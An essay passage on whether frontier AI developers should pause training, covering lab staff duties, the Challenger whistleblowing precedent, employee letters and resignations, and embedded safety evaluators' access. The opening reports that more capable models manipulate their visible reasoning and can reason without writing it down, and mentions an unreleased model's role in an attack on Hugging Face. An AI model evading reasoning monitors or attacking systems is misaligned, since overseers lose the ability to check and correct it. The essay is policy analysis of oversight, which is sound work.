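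The same essay contains evidence for caution, because stronger models can undermine a safety method as well as make one possible. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. More capable models are better at manipulating that reasoning, can think well without writing anything down, and increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise.

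He hopes that an automated AI researcher will help to solve alignment. Huxiu's commentary objects that this means using something its makers don't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. The commentary admits that scientists have often used instruments they did not fully understand, but an AI researcher, unlike a telescope, might have goals that conflict with those of the people using it. People would need independent ways to check its results.

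Some of this work is possible with models that already exist. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of its AI agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring, so it falls well short of automated alignment research. But it shows that a developer can pause pretraining and still have capable models for safety research.

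Safety researchers' need for strong models is a reason to exempt their experiments from a halt and to avoid halts so long that researchers have only outdated models to study, but not to train each new model as soon as possible. If existing models still fail in many unexplained ways, as the incidents of 2026 suggest, researchers can study those failures first.

### The belief that AI can be made safe

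Amodei's remaining reason is that he believes AI can be built safely. Unlike the others, this reason could justify not halting at all. If a developer's next model will be safe with the safeguards already in place, a halt would protect nobody from it, whatever rivals do and however little would be lost by halting.

An AI system that could be built safely may still be unsafe to build at the present speed. Amodei argues that the risk of AI development is not fixed but depends on how carefully people build. That is a good reason not to give up on AI, and also a reason to take more time whenever doing so would make the work more careful, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run.

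## What people without the power to halt must do

People's obligations to prevent harm from an AI system depend on how much control they have over it. Amodei could delay Anthropic's next training run because he runs the company, but most of the people who build or test its models could only ask him to.

| Role | Strongest act available | When a warning is all anyone can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and board | Order a halt | When the danger is beyond the company's control, as with published weights |
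| Safety lead with a veto | Refuse approval | After someone with more authority has overruled the refusal |
| Engineer on the run | Use an emergency stop, or refuse to work on the run | When the run is no emergency and would continue without them |
| Outside evaluator | Publish the findings, or refuse to vouch for the model | Nearly always |
| Former employee | Publish or testify about what they saw | Always |

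A safety lead's veto may be weaker than it looks, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets its safety staff make the final decision alone. A safety lead who is overruled should appeal to the board, which can still order a halt.

The engineer's case is the least obvious, because an engineer may be physically able to stop a run. An engineer who does so without permission will probably lose their job and delay the run by only a few hours, since colleagues can restart it from a saved copy of the weights. But if an agent is breaking into another company's computers, those hours matter, and the engineer should stop the run. OpenAI's August procedure already tells staff to do so unless they can quickly rule out a breach.

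### The engineers who advised against launching Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. After a cold launch in January 1985, he found that hot gas had blown past some of the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. That July he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

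On the evening of 27 January 1986, the forecast for Florida was a freezing night. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a conference call not to launch Challenger below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on that earlier flight. NASA's managers objected strongly, but one said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Boisjoly and a colleague repeated their case until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

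Boisjoly had no power to stop the launch, but Lund and the other managers could have stopped it just by letting their engineers' advice stand. The engineers' warning made the managers' decision harder to excuse, since they could no longer say they didn't know, and it did not discharge their duty.

Refusing to sign a recommendation does not halt anything if someone else can sign it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, but his superior signed it instead and faxed it.

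The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision had never heard of the engineers' objection. Boisjoly might have tried to reach them overnight, but he had only a few hours and could reasonably have expected the managers on the call to pass the objection on. AI researchers usually have more time, so they have more reason to check that a warning has reached someone who can act on it.

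### When an employee must go public

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known test for reporting a danger outside one's company in his textbook *Business Ethics*. An employee may go public when:

1. the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public,
2. the employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior, and
3. the superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board if possible.

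Going public becomes a duty if two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

On the night before the launch, Boisjoly probably did not meet the fourth condition. The engineers had worrying data from earlier flights but could not prove that the cold would make the joints fail.

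Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), objects that the test does not even fit Boisjoly, one of the most admired whistleblowers. Boisjoly gave the commission his evidence after the crew had died, too late to prevent that harm. Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. Roughly, people must speak out, even without good odds of success, when they justifiably and correctly believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

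This disagreement matters a lot for AI staff because they will rarely meet De George's last two conditions. Much of the evidence is confidential, and even METR, which read an internal report in October, found the evidence too weak to confidently rule misalignment in or out. Using internal channels can also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner says a security memo he took to OpenAI's board was a major reason for his dismissal, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The company had also accused him of sharing sensitive information with outsiders.

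ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that it dismissed them for violating its rules on handling sensitive information. Even if a company needs such rules, enforcing them against its critics may frighten other employees into silence.

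Under De George's test, most AI employees would not have to speak publicly. Fewer would be exempt under Davis's, and the duty would be strongest for those whose daily work makes the models more capable. Davis's account seems the better guide for these employees because they help create the danger, though they must still be right that their company is doing wrong.

### What staff said in 2026

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures soon after publication and reproduced a breakdown by company, which showed that about 9.8% of Anthropic's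 staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Signing the letter was close to the strongest public step a junior engineer could take short of refusing work. But Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed too, and both companies endorsed the letter. Their signatures count for less because they can slow their own companies' work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, "it'd be closed immediately". But a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures, and many who signed were unsure whether a slowdown was needed yet.

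Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went further on 8 September. He resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he left the industry altogether, and he complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

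Coxon, whose post had over 115 million views according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. His sincerity is therefore easier to believe than that of an executive who issues the same warning while preparing a share sale.

The journalist Ian Krietzberg objected that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about what they did (Fortune, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Coxon, then, had no documented evidence that would have obliged him to go public under De George's test. His post was useful testimony about what the people building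 AI believe, but it gives a regulator little to act on.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If Marks is right, the people with the most power to halt are also the most worried.

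### Leaving, staying or refusing

Someone who leaves stops contributing to the danger and can speak more freely. But the company can hire a replacement, perhaps a less worried one, and the person who left no longer sees what is happening inside. Coxon also urged his colleagues not to put their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'".

The argument for staying is much stronger for Hubinger than it would have been for Coxon. If an alignment researcher resigns, the company can still build the model, perhaps with less understanding of how it could go wrong. A pretraining researcher who stays to be a good influence spends most of the week making models more capable. But safety work can also give a company the confidence to release something it would otherwise have held back. Anyone who stays for the sake of influence should decide beforehand what would make them leave, or they can keep finding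 reasons to stay.

A third option is to keep the job and refuse particular work. A researcher could decline to help with a run that lacks adequate safeguards but still build the tools that monitor it. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that he would not be okay working on resuming capabilities development at OpenAI without much stronger assurances than the company had given publicly. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thought nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab at that point. Irving thought that one person or company stopping makes it easier for others to stop, and he denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do.

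People who can't halt a system individually can sometimes do so by refusing together to work on it. Suppose 12 people know how to manage a company's largest training run, and the company needs at least nine of them. If three refuse, the run continues. If a fourth refuses, it stops until the company finds or trains a replacement. Each of the first three could truthfully say that refusing alone would achieve nothing, but any four of the 12 could halt the run together. They could coordinate by signing a pledge to refuse that takes effect only once four people have signed.

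Employees have delayed or reversed company decisions before. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and that Google had postponed it. Google eventually sold such a service. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Although those employees weren't trying to stop a dangerous project, they showed that a board can struggle to enforce a decision its staff reject.

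Most collective action on AI has stopped short of refusing to work. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes hundreds of staff urging their companies to keep refusing Pentagon demands over mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Asking leaders to refuse is much less risky than refusing to work. Staff may also have less time than they think to use their power to withhold work, because a company needs fewer people to cooperate as AI does more of its research.

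### What the evaluators inside the companies can do

Outside evaluators have gained far better access since the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

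OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms for two of these organisations, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
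|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Embedded staff for six weeks from early December |
| May see | Most of what the company's risk team sees | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests |
| May publish | Its risk analysis, with no company veto | Two reports | A report on released models only |
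| Company may remove | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May block a run or release | No | No | No |

At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

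In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that few can talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved.

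Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Similarly, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic's redactions significantly affected its November findings. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing.

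Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a more serious limit because a company could still withhold those models from everyone. An unreleased model played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. A private warning to people who can halt a system may protect the public better than a published warning to people who can't, but NASA's top officials never received such a private warning.

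Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. A month later, Anthropic announced terms that give it no veto over publication, which answers part of the criticism. But METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decides what happens after METR reports a danger.

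### Whether a company can leave the warning to others

Letting staff and evaluators speak freely is valuable because a company may otherwise never learn that it ought to stop. But its executives, like Thiokol's managers, still have to act on what they hear. If they can't answer a warning that calls for a halt, letting critics publish it doesn't fulfill the company's duty.

A company could give these warnings more force by agreeing that a written objection from its evaluators delays a run for two weeks, unless the board overrules them and publishes its reasons. NASA's manager accepted something similar when he said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. That arrangement failed because the people who controlled the advice wanted to please NASA, their customer. A company that adopts such a rule should therefore give the power to object to people who gain nothing from the run and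 whom it cannot easily replace.
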